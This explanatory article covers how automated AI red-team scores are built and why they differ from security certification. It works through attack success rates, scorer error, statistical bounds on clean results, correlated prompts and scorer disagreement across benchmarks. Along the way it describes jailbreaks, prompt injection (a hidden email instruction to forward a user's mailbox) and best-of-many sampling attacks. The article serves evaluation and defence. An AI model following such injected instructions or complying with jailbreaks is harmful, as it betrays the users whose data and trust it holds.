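# AI security scores and security certification: how the two are confused, and how evaluation reports should state their limits

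## Development scores and security certificates: what each one is

AI security testing means attacking an AI system under controlled conditions to find out where it fails. Much of this testing is now automated. One program sends the system hundreds or thousands of hostile inputs, another grades the responses, and the result is a score, such as the percentage of attacks that worked. Developers use the score to compare versions of a system and decide what to repair. Security certification is a separate, older practice. An independent body examines a product or an organisation against stated requirements and, if it meets them, issues a formal statement saying so. Buyers rely on these statements when they cannot inspect the product themselves.

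A sales page can show both a test score and a certificate, and a hurried reader may take a high score as giving the same assurance as a certificate. Assurance here means justified confidence in a stated claim about a stated system. Whether a score can support such confidence depends on how testers produce it.

### How an automated security test works

Practitioners often call this work red teaming. NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement and evaluation, describes it as "adversarial probing of AI systems to identify vulnerabilities". *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) breaks an automated test of this kind into its parts.

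The target is an AI system in one configuration. A language model's behavior depends on its system prompt (the standing instructions that an application's designer places before the user's text) and on settings such as temperature, which controls how random its answers are. The attacks usually start from a list of plain harmful requests, which an attack method transforms, for example by appending an instruction to begin the answer with certain words. A scorer marks each response 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed. The scorer can be a person, a program that searches for fixed phrases, or another language model following written instructions. An aggregation rule then combines these marks into one figure.

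The usual figure is the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that the scorer judges to have succeeded. For n base requests P₁ to Pₙ, each tried once, it is

ASR = (1/n) × Σ J( L(τ(Pᵢ); φ); Pᵢ )

where τ is the transformation that turns a request into an attack, L is the target, φ is its configuration and J is the scorer. Each of these is a choice that the tester made, so the rate can move while the underlying model stays the same. The aggregation rule matters too. A tester who allows five tries per request and counts a success if any of them works will never get a lower rate than one who counts only the first try.

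The scorer is also a substitute for the real criterion. If a company's policy defines what the system must not do, that criterion is how an expert on the policy would rule on each response. Chouldechova and colleagues describe automated judges as often highly imperfect substitutes. The criterion can be wrong too. A tester could define failure as any response containing the word "hibiscus" and measure it without error, but the result would have no bearing on safety. Such a test lacks construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property that people say it measures.

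The choice of attacks depends on a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they want, and what knowledge, access and effort they bring. Two kinds of attack are very common in tests of language models. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it is meant to refuse, and the attacker is normally the user. In a prompt injection, the attacker places instructions or other content in material that the system reads, to redirect what it does. For example, an email might contain hidden instructions for an AI assistant to forward its user's whole mailbox to a stranger, making the user the victim. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines prompt injection slightly more broadly, as an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt from a more trusted party. It calls the email case "indirect" and injections that users type themselves "direct".

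Threat models also differ in whether the attacker adapts. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and changes the attack in response, so a fixed list of prompts cannot simulate one. The difference is large in practice. NIST reports that one research team circumvented 13 published defences against manipulated inputs by designing attacks for each of them.

A testing pipeline at GovTech Singapore, a government technology agency, shows how these parts fit together. In *Measuring What Matters*, Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025) tested two public-facing chatbots with 1,600 basic prompts and 33,600 more made by applying attack templates to the basic set. They sent the prompts to the complete applications, including filters and document search, and examined only the responses. A language model judged whether each chatbot had refused. The safety score is the percentage of safe responses, so an attack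 success rate of 10% gives a score of 90%. The tests concerned harmful content and unqualified advice more than intrusion, but the method is the same. The paper states a modest threat model of simple or common attacks by "an average or reasonably knowledgeable user".

### The score as a guide for developers

Goh and colleagues recommend treating the first result as a baseline to improve on. Breaking the score down by type of risk helps a team find weak spots. They add that a perfect score does not imply zero risk, because models respond with some randomness, scorers make mistakes and the prompts cover only part of what attackers might try. An application with a poor score may still be fit for release, since measures outside the model, such as requiring users to log in, can reduce the risk.

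*Guidance metric* is a convenient name for a score of this sort, which guides development or comparison without any promise about security in use. Neither NIST's glossary of AI attacks nor the international vocabulary of certification defines the term, although some researchers make the same distinction in their own words. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026), a proposal for listing and scoring the authority held by an AI agent (software that takes actions towards a goal), compared its main risk score with a second formula. The two ranked agents fairly similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.73, but gave an agent the same one of five labels only 46% of the time. The paper recommends the score "as a triage signal and change detector, not as an automated certification".

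Suppose a company builds an assistant that answers customers' emails. It runs 200 attacks against version 1, and 40 succeed, for a safety score of 80. It then changes the system prompt and runs the same attacks against version 2, with the same scorer and the same other settings. This time 20 succeed, for a score of 90. Because the test conditions were the same, the halved attack success rate suggests that the change helped. If 15 of the 20 remaining successes involve instructions hidden in attachments, the team also knows what to work on next.

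A retailer deciding whether to deploy version 2 has learned much less. It wants to connect the assistant to its refund system, which the test did not include. Real attackers will not pick attacks at random from the list of 200, and anyone who finds one that works can reuse it. The score also counts an attack that produces a rude reply the same as one that leaks a customer's address. The retailer might reasonably deploy even version 1 if its staff approve every outgoing message, but refuse to deploy version 2 without that review.

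Chouldechova and colleagues name the steps the retailer would have to take. The descriptive claim is that 20 of these 200 attacks succeeded. The inferential claim is that similar attacks would succeed about as often, and the evaluative claim is that the system is therefore safer, or safe enough. They compare this with a drug trial in which 65% of treated patients survive three years, against 40% of the control group. Calling the drug superior means generalising to patients outside the trial and deciding how to weigh survival against side effects and cost. The retailer likewise has to decide how much risk to accept, and more testing on the same 200 attacks could not settle that.

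Even so, test results create confidence. Goh and colleagues report that stakeholders who had worried about the two chatbots felt more confident after the testing. Some of that confidence was justified, because the teams had dealt with problems that the tests exposed. But the testers say they can offer no formal guarantee. The general guidance doesn't give readers much help either, since NAAIMES's best-practice document on automated evaluations does not cover red-team testing or the interpretation of results.

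### What a certificate consists of

ISO/IEC 17000, a vocabulary published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2020) and the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines conformity assessment as the demonstration that something fulfils specified requirements. Certification is one form of conformity assessment, defined as "third-party attestation" about an object. Attestation means issuing a statement, based on a decision, that fulfilment of the requirements has been demonstrated. Security certification is certification against security requirements.

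For such a statement to mean anything, it must cover a defined object, which can be a product, process, service, person or whole organisation. The requirements must be stated, usually in a published standard or regulation, so that outsiders can look up what the object had to meet. ISO allows requirements to be detailed or general, but vaguer requirements make a certificate weaker. The certifying body must be independent of the provider and have no interest in the object as a user. A separate procedure, accreditation, checks the certifying body's competence and impartiality.

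The certificate also has a scope, meaning the range or characteristics of the objects it covers. For AI products, the scope is easy to leave vague. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Lenny Zeltser advises buyers to identify which agent, tools, model versions and data flows an audit covered. Zeltser warns that if the scope is given only as "the agent", the certificate usually will not cover what the buyer uses.

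Finally, the statement can expire on a set date, or the certifying body can keep it valid through surveillance, which means repeating some or all of the assessment at intervals. The body can also suspend or withdraw the certificate, for instance when the object no longer meets the requirements. Under a draft revision of ISO's guidelines for certification schemes (ISO, 2025), a scheme's rules can also set how much an object may change before it needs a new assessment. ISO lists a final draft of that revision, which would replace the 2013 edition, as awaiting approval. The rule on changes may be the most demanding one for AI, since developers can replace a model or rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon.

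The steps in the 2025 draft also show where an attack score belongs. Assessors first select what to examine, then determine its characteristics by testing, inspection or audit. Someone then reviews whether that evidence is suitable and adequate, and decides whether it shows that the requirements are met. The body issues a statement only after that decision. Test results, according to ISO, apply only to the items tested, whereas the final statement can cover the entire object. For example, a laboratory might break ten helmets, and the certificate might cover the whole production line because a reviewer has accepted that the ten represent the rest. An automated attack score is a test result in this sense. It can serve as evidence for a certificate, and a scheme could even require a particular score ("no more than 2% of this attack set may succeed"). The certificate would then have all the limits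 of the attack set.

A certificate also has limits. ISO notes that the assurance from a certificate does not by itself provide "contractual or other legal guarantees".

### Declarations and audit opinions

Developers often state that their own products meet a standard. ISO calls this a declaration, or first-party attestation. The work still counts as first-party if the developer pays a consultant to do it on the developer's behalf and under its control. A declaration may be accurate, but the reader has to trust a party that benefits from being believed.

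An audit collects and evaluates evidence about how far an object meets requirements, and is often used to support a certificate. An audit opinion, by contrast, is the auditor's reasoned conclusion about a stated subject, which the customer must read and weigh. The best-known example among software vendors is the SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a service company's controls under the rules of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Accountants call this an attestation too, which adds to the confusion, and vendors sometimes call themselves "SOC 2 certified". ISO makes a similar distinction for verification reports, whose conclusions cover only the evidence the verifier examined.

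The table compares a development score with a security certificate in its full form.

| | Development score | Security certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Question answered | How often did these attacks succeed against this configuration, according to this scorer? | Does this defined object meet these stated requirements? |
| Who decides | The developer or researcher who picks the attacks, the scorer and any threshold | An independent body, following the rules of a scheme |
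| What is held fixed | The test, so that versions of the system can vary | The requirements and the certified object, within permitted changes |
| What a good result permits one to say | "Version 2 resisted more of these attacks than version 1" | "An independent body found that this object, within this scope, met these requirements" |
| What happens when the system changes | The developer runs the test again; the old score describes the old version | The scheme's rules determine whether the certificate stands, needs a reassessment or lapses |

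### Three meanings of "certify"

Researchers in machine learning also use "certify" in a mathematical sense that involves no certification body. There it means proving that no attack of a defined kind can change a model's output. NIST describes one such technique, randomized smoothing, for classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. The method adds random noise to an input many times over and returns the category that the classifier picks most often. Suppose that, under noise with standard deviation σ, the leading category comes up with probability at least p_A and any other with probability at most p_B. A theorem by Cohen and colleagues then guarantees the same answer for every alteration of the input smaller than

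R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function and the size of an alteration is its straight-line distance from the original. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R comes to about 0.64. Within that distance even an attacker with complete knowledge of the model cannot change the answer, which is a much stronger result than any test score. The guarantee is also very narrow. It applies to one input at a time and to one way of measuring alterations, and NIST notes that the method typically certifies only a subset of the test samples. Formal verification, which proves properties of the network directly, scales poorly and handles only certain mathematical operations. Neither technique comes close to covering a chatbot that accepts any text at all, and Goh and colleagues regard theoretical guarantees for such systems as impossible, given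 the almost infinite range of possible prompts.

Certification in the statistical sense is weaker than a proof. An evaluator "certifies", at a stated level of confidence, that a system's failure rate is below some figure, called an upper confidence bound. The failure rate is an average over attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test, so a particular attack may still work every time. A vendor could truthfully call a system "certified" in the mathematical or the statistical sense even if no independent body had ever examined it.

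## What a clean test result can prove statistically

Suppose a tester runs 520 attacks against a chatbot and none succeeds. A chatbot that fails once in every 1,000 attempts would pass this test more often than not, so an attack success rate of 0% does not prove that the chatbot is secure. The tester can, however, work out how high the true failure rate might still be.

### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that a single attack succeeds. If the n attacks are independent, so that knowing one result is no help in predicting another, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

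(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the failure rate were higher than the bound, a clean result would occur less than one time in 20. For 520 attacks, the bound is 0.57%, or about one successful attack in 174 attempts. For n attacks, the bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for a small failure rate p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. This approximation gives 0.58% for 520 attacks.

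Statisticians call this the rule of three. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained it in a 1983 article for doctors, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues advised surgeons to remember it whenever they read of a complication rate of zero. AI security researchers have begun to report such bounds too. *DefenseComposer* (2026), a paper on protecting AI agents from prompt injection, gives an upper bound of 8.8% for zero successes in 40 runs. The formula above gives 7.2%. The paper's figure is higher because it comes from a two-sided 95% interval, which allows only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end.

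The bound is a ceiling, so it is a mistake to use it as an estimate. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, the rule can make unobserved side effects seem more common than they are. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several bounds compounds the overestimate. If a system passes ten separate tests of 520 attacks, one for each type of harm, the ten bounds add up to 5.7%, but ten independent clean results would put the total of the ten failure rates below about 0.58%.

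### How often a bad system passes

The same formula also gives the chance that a system with a known failure rate passes. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calls this the false-certification probability. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, a test of 520 independent attacks finds no failures 59.4% of the time, and the tester needs 2,995 attacks to bring that chance below 5%. If the true rate is 1%, the chance of a clean result in 520 attacks is only 0.5%, and 299 attacks are enough to bring it below 5%.

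The 59.4% is the chance of a clean result if the failure rate is 0.1%. It is easily confused with the chance that a system with a clean result has that failure rate, which also depends on how likely that rate was before the test.

Kaur deals with this by comparing two hypotheses. Under the first, the system is unsafe and fails at a rate p_u. Under the second, it is acceptable and fails at a lower rate p_s, which Kaur sets at half of p_u because safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction. A clean result has the likelihood ratio

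Λ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]ⁿ

Multiplying the prior odds that the system is unsafe by the likelihood ratio Λ gives the new odds, so a ratio of 1 means that the evaluator has learned nothing from the test. Suppose an unsafe system has a failure rate of 1% and a safe one 0.5%, and the evaluator initially thinks the two equally likely. A clean result on 520 attacks then has a ratio of 0.073, and the probability that the system is unsafe falls from 50% to about 7%. If the rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77 and the probability falls only to about 44%.

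An evaluator can also start from a required ratio, which Kaur calls τ, and solve for the number of attacks:

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]

An evaluator can set τ by comparing how bad each wrong decision would be. If deploying an unsafe system would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely, τ is 0.01. Kaur arranges the results from the weakest claim to the strongest. The numbers are counts of clean independent trials, and each column is a failure rate the evaluator wants to rule out.

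| Claim | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An upper bound on the failure rate, at 95% confidence | any number | any number | any number | any number |
| The odds that the system is unsafe fall by half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| An unsafe system would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds fall to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
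| The odds fall to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

For common failures, then, a modest benchmark supports a strong claim. AdvBench, a widely used list of 520 harmful requests, is large enough to cut the odds to a tenth in the first column, if its prompts count as independent. Kaur considers this claim stronger than any that developers currently make in their safety reports, and argues that critics who call safety benchmarks worthless have overcorrected. But the "acceptable" system in that column still fails once in 200 attempts. Whether that is acceptable depends on what a failure does and how many attempts attackers get.

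Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, which is part of a security company. This affiliation has little bearing on the arithmetic, which is elementary, as Kaur says, and can be redone by anyone. It could matter more for the failure rates, which Kaur assumed. Published estimates of these rates for leading models are sparse.

### Failures too rare for a benchmark

The table shows that the required number of trials grows tenfold each time the failure rate falls to a tenth, until nobody can run the test. Kaur takes 100,000 independent trials as the practical limit and asks only that a clean result halve the odds. The lowest failure rate for which this works is about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000. For rarer failures, Kaur advises evaluators to stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. Kaur does not claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, has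 a failure rate below this limit, because nobody has good figures for how often models fail in those areas.

Engineers faced this problem long before chatbots. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a control system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be at most one in a billion. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would be 114 years.

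More efficient sampling can move the limit. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular question when such answers are very rare. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers common, then sampled answers from the altered model and weighted each by how probable it was under the original model compared with the altered one. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition, and could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. But it requires access to the model's weights, and the team tested it on fairly small open models answering single questions. If the same reduction applied to whole benchmarks, Kaur's limit would move by about one column of the table.

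*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) instead measures how the highest failure probabilities grow as a test gets larger, and extends the trend from 1,000 queries to 100,000. The forecasts were often accurate, though the paper says they can be sensitive to the choice of test questions. Kaur's theorems cover only clean results from independent trials, so they don't rule out such methods. Kaur calls how well adaptive testing works on rare harms the most important question the theorems leave open.

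### One failure against none

When failures are rare, a single successful attack is stronger evidence than a clean result. Suppose an unsafe system fails on 0.01% of attacks and a safe one on 0.005%. A clean result on 520 attacks then lowers the odds that the system is unsafe by about 3%, while one success among the 520 nearly doubles them.

When failures are more common, a clean result is stronger evidence than one successful attack. For a test of 520 attacks, Kaur puts the point where the two are equally strong at an unsafe rate of 0.13%. At 0.2%, a clean result multiplies the odds by 0.59, while one successful attack multiplies them by only 1.19. The crossing point falls as the test grows, to about 0.0007% with 100,000 trials.

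Kaur's main example is a failure rate of 1%, where a clean result carries 1.4 times the evidence of one failure. The figure is correct, but at that rate both results are evidence that the system is acceptable. In 520 attacks, an unsafe system would fail about five times and an acceptable one between two and three times, so a single failure cuts the odds that the system is unsafe to about 0.15 of what they were. With 520 attacks, one failure lowers those odds whenever the unsafe rate is above roughly 0.27%.

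The statistics in this section concern how often a system fails. In security, the question is often whether anyone can break the system at all, since attackers can reuse a prompt that works. One success that testers can reproduce is almost conclusive evidence that someone can, but a clean result is hardly evidence either way.

### Comparing two systems

Showing that one system is safer than another takes more data than bounding one system's failure rate. A test's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real difference. Kaur simulated comparisons on eight evaluation suites between a system that fails 1% of the time and one that fails 0.5% of the time. AdvBench would detect the difference 22.6% of the time, and HarmBench, a similar collection of 400 prompts, would detect it 18.7% of the time. A tester would need about 3,679 prompts for each system to reach 80% power.

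Power ranged from 14.9% to 59.3% across the eight suites, but the suites at both ends do not measure attacks. XSTest, with 250 prompts, checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, and SafetyBench, with 2,100, is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Kaur acknowledges this and says the figures are not a ranking. The power figures also depend on the assumed failure rate, and at a rate of 8%, half of the suites have adequate power.

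### Prompts that are near copies

Every figure so far assumes that the attacks are independent, but in real test sets they rarely are. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) compared the prompts in AdvBench with one another and found that more than 45% were nearly identical to at least one other prompt. If a model refuses one request for instructions on identity theft, its refusal of a slightly reworded version adds little new evidence.

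Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here m is the average number of prompts in a family of similar prompts, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same family, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. Suppose the 520 prompts form 52 families of ten and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so the test is about as precise as one with 520 / 1.9 ≈ 274 independent prompts.

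Kaur warns against putting 274 into the formula for the upper bound, because the design effect is only an approximation for variances. Kaur instead recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate differ between families. Under that model, the upper bound in this example rises from 0.57% to about 0.82%, and the chance that a system with a failure rate of 0.1% gets a clean result rises from 59.4% to about 69.5%.

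A correlation of 0.1 may be optimistic. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of questions about industrial maintenance, generated around 45 questions from each of its rules and measured a correlation of about 0.9 between questions from the same rule. The resulting design effect of roughly 40 increased the margin of error on a model's score from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Security tests built from templates could have the same problem, but their correlations would have to be measured separately.

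Running the same prompt many times adds only limited evidence. As the number of repeats grows, together they approach the value of 1/ρ independent results, where ρ is the correlation between repeats. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten repeated ratings of an item by a language model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that at temperature 0, a single run agreed with the verdict from five runs 98.7% of the time, so the other four added almost nothing. At temperature 1, the agreement was 90.3%.

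Repeats do help measure how a model responds to one particular prompt. Angell and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, 313 harmful requests. It responded harmfully to 1.6% of them when they took only its most likely answer, but to 74.0% at least once when they sampled 10,000 answers to each. Even so, the result for one wording is a poor predictor of the result for another. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000 after a harmless-looking rewording.

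Evaluators therefore have to say what they are counting. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model, which reported harmful answers for 4 of 328 prompts. That gives a range of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that lead to harmful answers. But Anthropic sampled five answers per prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful, so a reader cannot calculate the failure rate per answer, which is what a user would experience. The number of separate prompts also matters for the 720-run test of the coding agent Claude Code, discussed two sections below.

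Some newer papers avoid the problem by treating each family as a single unit. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on the memory of AI agents, estimates its uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole test cases at random, rather than the separate queries made from them. This method, the bootstrap, fails when no attack succeeded, because every redrawn sample is then also clean and the calculated range is 0% to 0%. *Cortex* (2026), a report on coding agents, points out that such a range is no evidence that the uncertainty is zero.

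An assessor who isn't sure whether a program's test runs are independent can end up less confident in its reliability after a perfect record than after one with a few failures. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows this in some scenarios. A long series of successes fits a reliable program, but it also fits a program whose runs tend to repeat the previous outcome.

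### Why an adaptive campaign is one trial

Each attempt by an adaptive attacker builds on the ones before, so the attempts are not statistically independent. Kaur counts 100 such prompts from one expert as a single trial, and *Cortex* adopts the same rule. A second trial requires another expert, or another random seed if the attacker is automated, and nothing may carry over from the first.

If each campaign counts as one trial, a single failed campaign is weak evidence about the success rate of further campaigns. The upper bound on that rate is 95% after one failed campaign and still 45% after five independent ones. A tester who counted 500 prompts instead of five campaigns would report an upper bound of 0.6%.

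A few campaigns can still be strong evidence if they break most unsafe systems and few acceptable ones. Kaur gives the example of a campaign that breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a system, the odds that the system is unsafe drop to a ninth of what they were. The same drop would take about 4,400 prompts from a fixed list at a failure rate of 0.1%. But if the campaign also broke 90% of acceptable systems, its failure would not change the odds. These percentages are illustrations, not measurements of a real attack method. To measure real rates, testers would have to run the campaign against systems they already know to be unsafe and others they know to be acceptable, which are harder to find. Kaur includes both rates in a reporting template and notes that almost no laboratory publishes even the rate for unsafe systems.

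### From the test to actual use

An upper bound applies to attacks drawn the same way as those in the test. In its guidance on benchmark statistics, NIST similarly distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across a wider population of similar questions, which must be calculated separately. Attacks on a deployed system may not resemble the test questions at all.

To apply a test result to actual use, the evaluator needs a linking assumption, which is some reason to think that the test inputs and the inputs in use are alike in the ways that matter. Without one, the bound places no limit on failures in use. All the failures could come from inputs that the test almost never includes but that users or attackers send constantly. The assumption is especially hard to defend for attackers, because they look for inputs that cause failures. Kaur found that AdvBench and HarmBench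 differed clearly from 9,089 real chatbot queries. That is unsurprising for tests that imitate attackers, and it doesn't show how closely the tests resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, works out how large the error can be. One example is a self-driving car whose test data contain hardly any snow and whose owner lives where it snows all winter. Suppose some condition of this kind occurs with probability ε in the test and δ in use, and that it raises the expected loss, measured from 0 to 1, by L. Then for any method of estimating the risk from m random test inputs, there is a system for which the expected error is at least

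(δL/4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

If a condition such as snow occurs in one of every 10,000 test inputs but in half of real use, and always causes a failure that would not otherwise happen, 520 tests leave an error of at least 12 percentage points. This worst case assumes a system that behaves perfectly until the condition appears. Testers who suspect that snow is a problem can test in it, and Srivastava's corresponding limit for testers who choose their own inputs is much weaker.

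## How scores change when the test changes and the model does not

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which changes if the tester defines success or the attacker differently. Running more attacks makes the estimate more precise, but the probability being estimated still depends on those definitions. Several experiments from 2026 show how much an unchanged AI model's score can vary.

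### What the rate is an estimate of

Chouldechova and colleagues define this probability in terms of a success criterion, the circumstances of the attack and a goal distribution, which describes what attackers want from the system and how often they want each thing. They call these three together a probabilistic threat model. In a test, the scorer stands in for the success criterion and the tester's list of prompts for the goal distribution.

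A comparison of two rates is meaningful if it meets two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, which means the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing. A drug trial that compared two-year survival on the new drug with three-year survival on the old one would fail this condition, no matter how many patients it enrolled. The second is measurement validity, which means each rate measures its own probability well. This requires suitable prompts and an accurate scorer.

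### Counting the best of many attempts

Chouldechova and colleagues found that a widely cited comparison of two jailbreaking methods lacked coherence. Huang and colleagues had reported that their own method, Generation Exploitation, succeeded on 89% of harmful requests to Llama 2 13B-Chat, an older open model from Meta, while another method, GCG, succeeded on 31%. GCG searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to the end of the request. Huang and colleagues let it search for 500 steps and then took one response per request. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. For this method, they sampled eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and used a separate model to pick the one most likely to count as a success.

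The extra attempts could explain much of the gap. If each response has a probability p of being harmful, the chance that at least one of K responses is harmful is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If a request produces a harmful answer in 1% of tries (p = 1%), the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 independent tries (K = 392) is 98%. The same request is therefore almost certain to count as a successful attack under a method that makes 392 tries, and almost certain to count as a failed one under a method that makes a single try.

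To isolate the effect of the settings, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models, with 49 responses to each request under each setting. The success rate for single responses stayed at about 20%, except at the highest temperatures. The rate for the best of 49 responses rose with temperature because the successes were spread over more requests. For example, if 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do, the rate is 20% whether the tester counts one response or the best of 49. If every request instead succeeds one time in five, the single-response rate is still 20%, but the best-of-49 rate is over 99.9%.

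Repeating a plain request can work about as well as a sophisticated attack. Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreaking methods on a set of 160 requests. When each request was sent once, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B Chat, 31% succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each request 50 times at a high temperature and got at least one harmful answer to 83% of them. In the study by Chu and colleagues, the best method reached 88%, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different scorers, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a new attack adds little if it cannot beat 50 repetitions of the plain request.

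Either way of counting can be right. Taking the best of 392 responses represents an attacker who can retry freely, while taking a single response is closer to an attacker whose account gets blocked after one suspicious request. Two scores are not comparable if they use different counts, and readers often cannot tell when this has happened. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers frequently define the rate ambiguously and leave its calculation out of the published code.

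### Harmless prompts and mistaken scorers

Even two rates with the same definition can mislead if the prompts are unsuitable, because a model that answers a harmless question gets a worse score. Chu and colleagues wrote their 160 requests to violate the usage policies of major AI providers, but one asks for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asks how adult websites' subscriptions work. In some categories, 80% to 94% of the requests succeeded without any attack. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy. They judged that answering one would clearly violate the policy, that seven were borderline and that two were clearly harmless.

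Scorers make mistakes too, and they may make different mistakes on different systems. Let α be the true attack success probability, TPR the share of harmful responses that the scorer flags, and FPR the share of harmless responses that it flags by mistake. The expected attack success rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally safe systems, each with a true rate of harmful responses of α = 0.5, and a scorer that is right 80% of the time on both. If the scorer flags 76% of harmful and 16% of harmless responses from the first system, its expected measured rate is 46%. If it flags 90% and 30% from the second, the expected measured rate is 60%. The scorer's overall accuracy doesn't reveal this difference in error rates. A tester who knows both error rates for each system can solve for α and get the true 50% in both cases, but studies rarely report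 a scorer's accuracy separately for each system.

A scorer's accuracy can vary with the model being tested. An earlier jailbreaking study reported that two scorers often misclassified a particular kind of safe response from Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, as harmful, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Accuracy can also vary with the attack method. Appended strings of gibberish may cause a model to give rambling, invented answers, which common scorers tend to count as successful attacks.

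Red teaming can still be useful without a perfect scorer. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that much of it is meant to find examples of bad behavior, not to measure a rate. Their objections apply when someone compares rates.

### Five prompt sets and five scorers

In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much of a score comes from the prompts and how much from the scorer. They used five benchmarks that test whether models comply with harmful requests. All five draw their categories of harm from the usage policies of major AI providers, so a reader might expect them to measure much the same thing. Each benchmark has a prompt set and a scorer, and the researchers paired every prompt set with every scorer to make 25 versions of the test.

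They ran all 25 on 13 open models. Four were standard chat models, three were "abliterated" models (modified to stop them refusing), and six were popular fine-tuned models, including some adapted for finance or medicine. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers graded the same answers, so the model's randomness cannot explain why two scorers disagree about a prompt set.

The five scorers disagreed sharply about the answers to one prompt set, which comes from a benchmark called ForbiddenQuestions.

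| Scorer | What it looks for | Share of answers to the ForbiddenQuestions prompts rated unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Some level of answer to the question | 97.4% |
| StrongREJECT | An answer that does not refuse and is specific and convincing | about 45% |
| HarmEval | Anything that raises an ethical concern | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | At least 4 out of 5 on a scale of policy violation | about 29% |
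| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | about 12% |

A developer could accurately report, from the same answers, either that these models fail almost always or that they fail about one time in eight. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer also rated nearly everything unsafe on the other prompt sets. Its scores therefore barely differed between models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell left it out of their model comparisons. Tests can also become less useful when models score as safe on nearly everything. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have saturated commonly used robustness tests, which is why OpenAI trained a stronger automated attacker.

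Khan and Hadfield-Menell then compared the two sources of variation. The share of unsafe answers had a median standard deviation of 0.155 when they swapped the scorer and kept the prompts, and 0.099 when they swapped the prompts and kept the scorer. This suggests that the scorer matters more than the prompts, but the evidence is thin. Swapping the scorer had the larger effect for only 8 of the 13 models, and the p-value was 0.05 on a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in one direction only. A two-sided test would give roughly 0.10. The researchers call the result suggestive. There is much better evidence that scorers matter a great deal, because the table above doesn't depend on this test.

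The JailbreakBench scorer's results varied least between prompt sets, with a standard deviation of 0.056, against 0.142 for StrongREJECT. Khan and Hadfield-Menell attribute this to its strict rule that an answer must contain specific harmful details to be rated unsafe. Another reason may be that it rates few answers unsafe, which leaves less room for variation. Low variation does not show that a scorer's ratings are correct. Scorers disagreed most about answers to the HarmEval prompts, which its creators had filtered for toxic wording, and agreed more on prompt sets whose creators had picked questions with specific, checkable answers.

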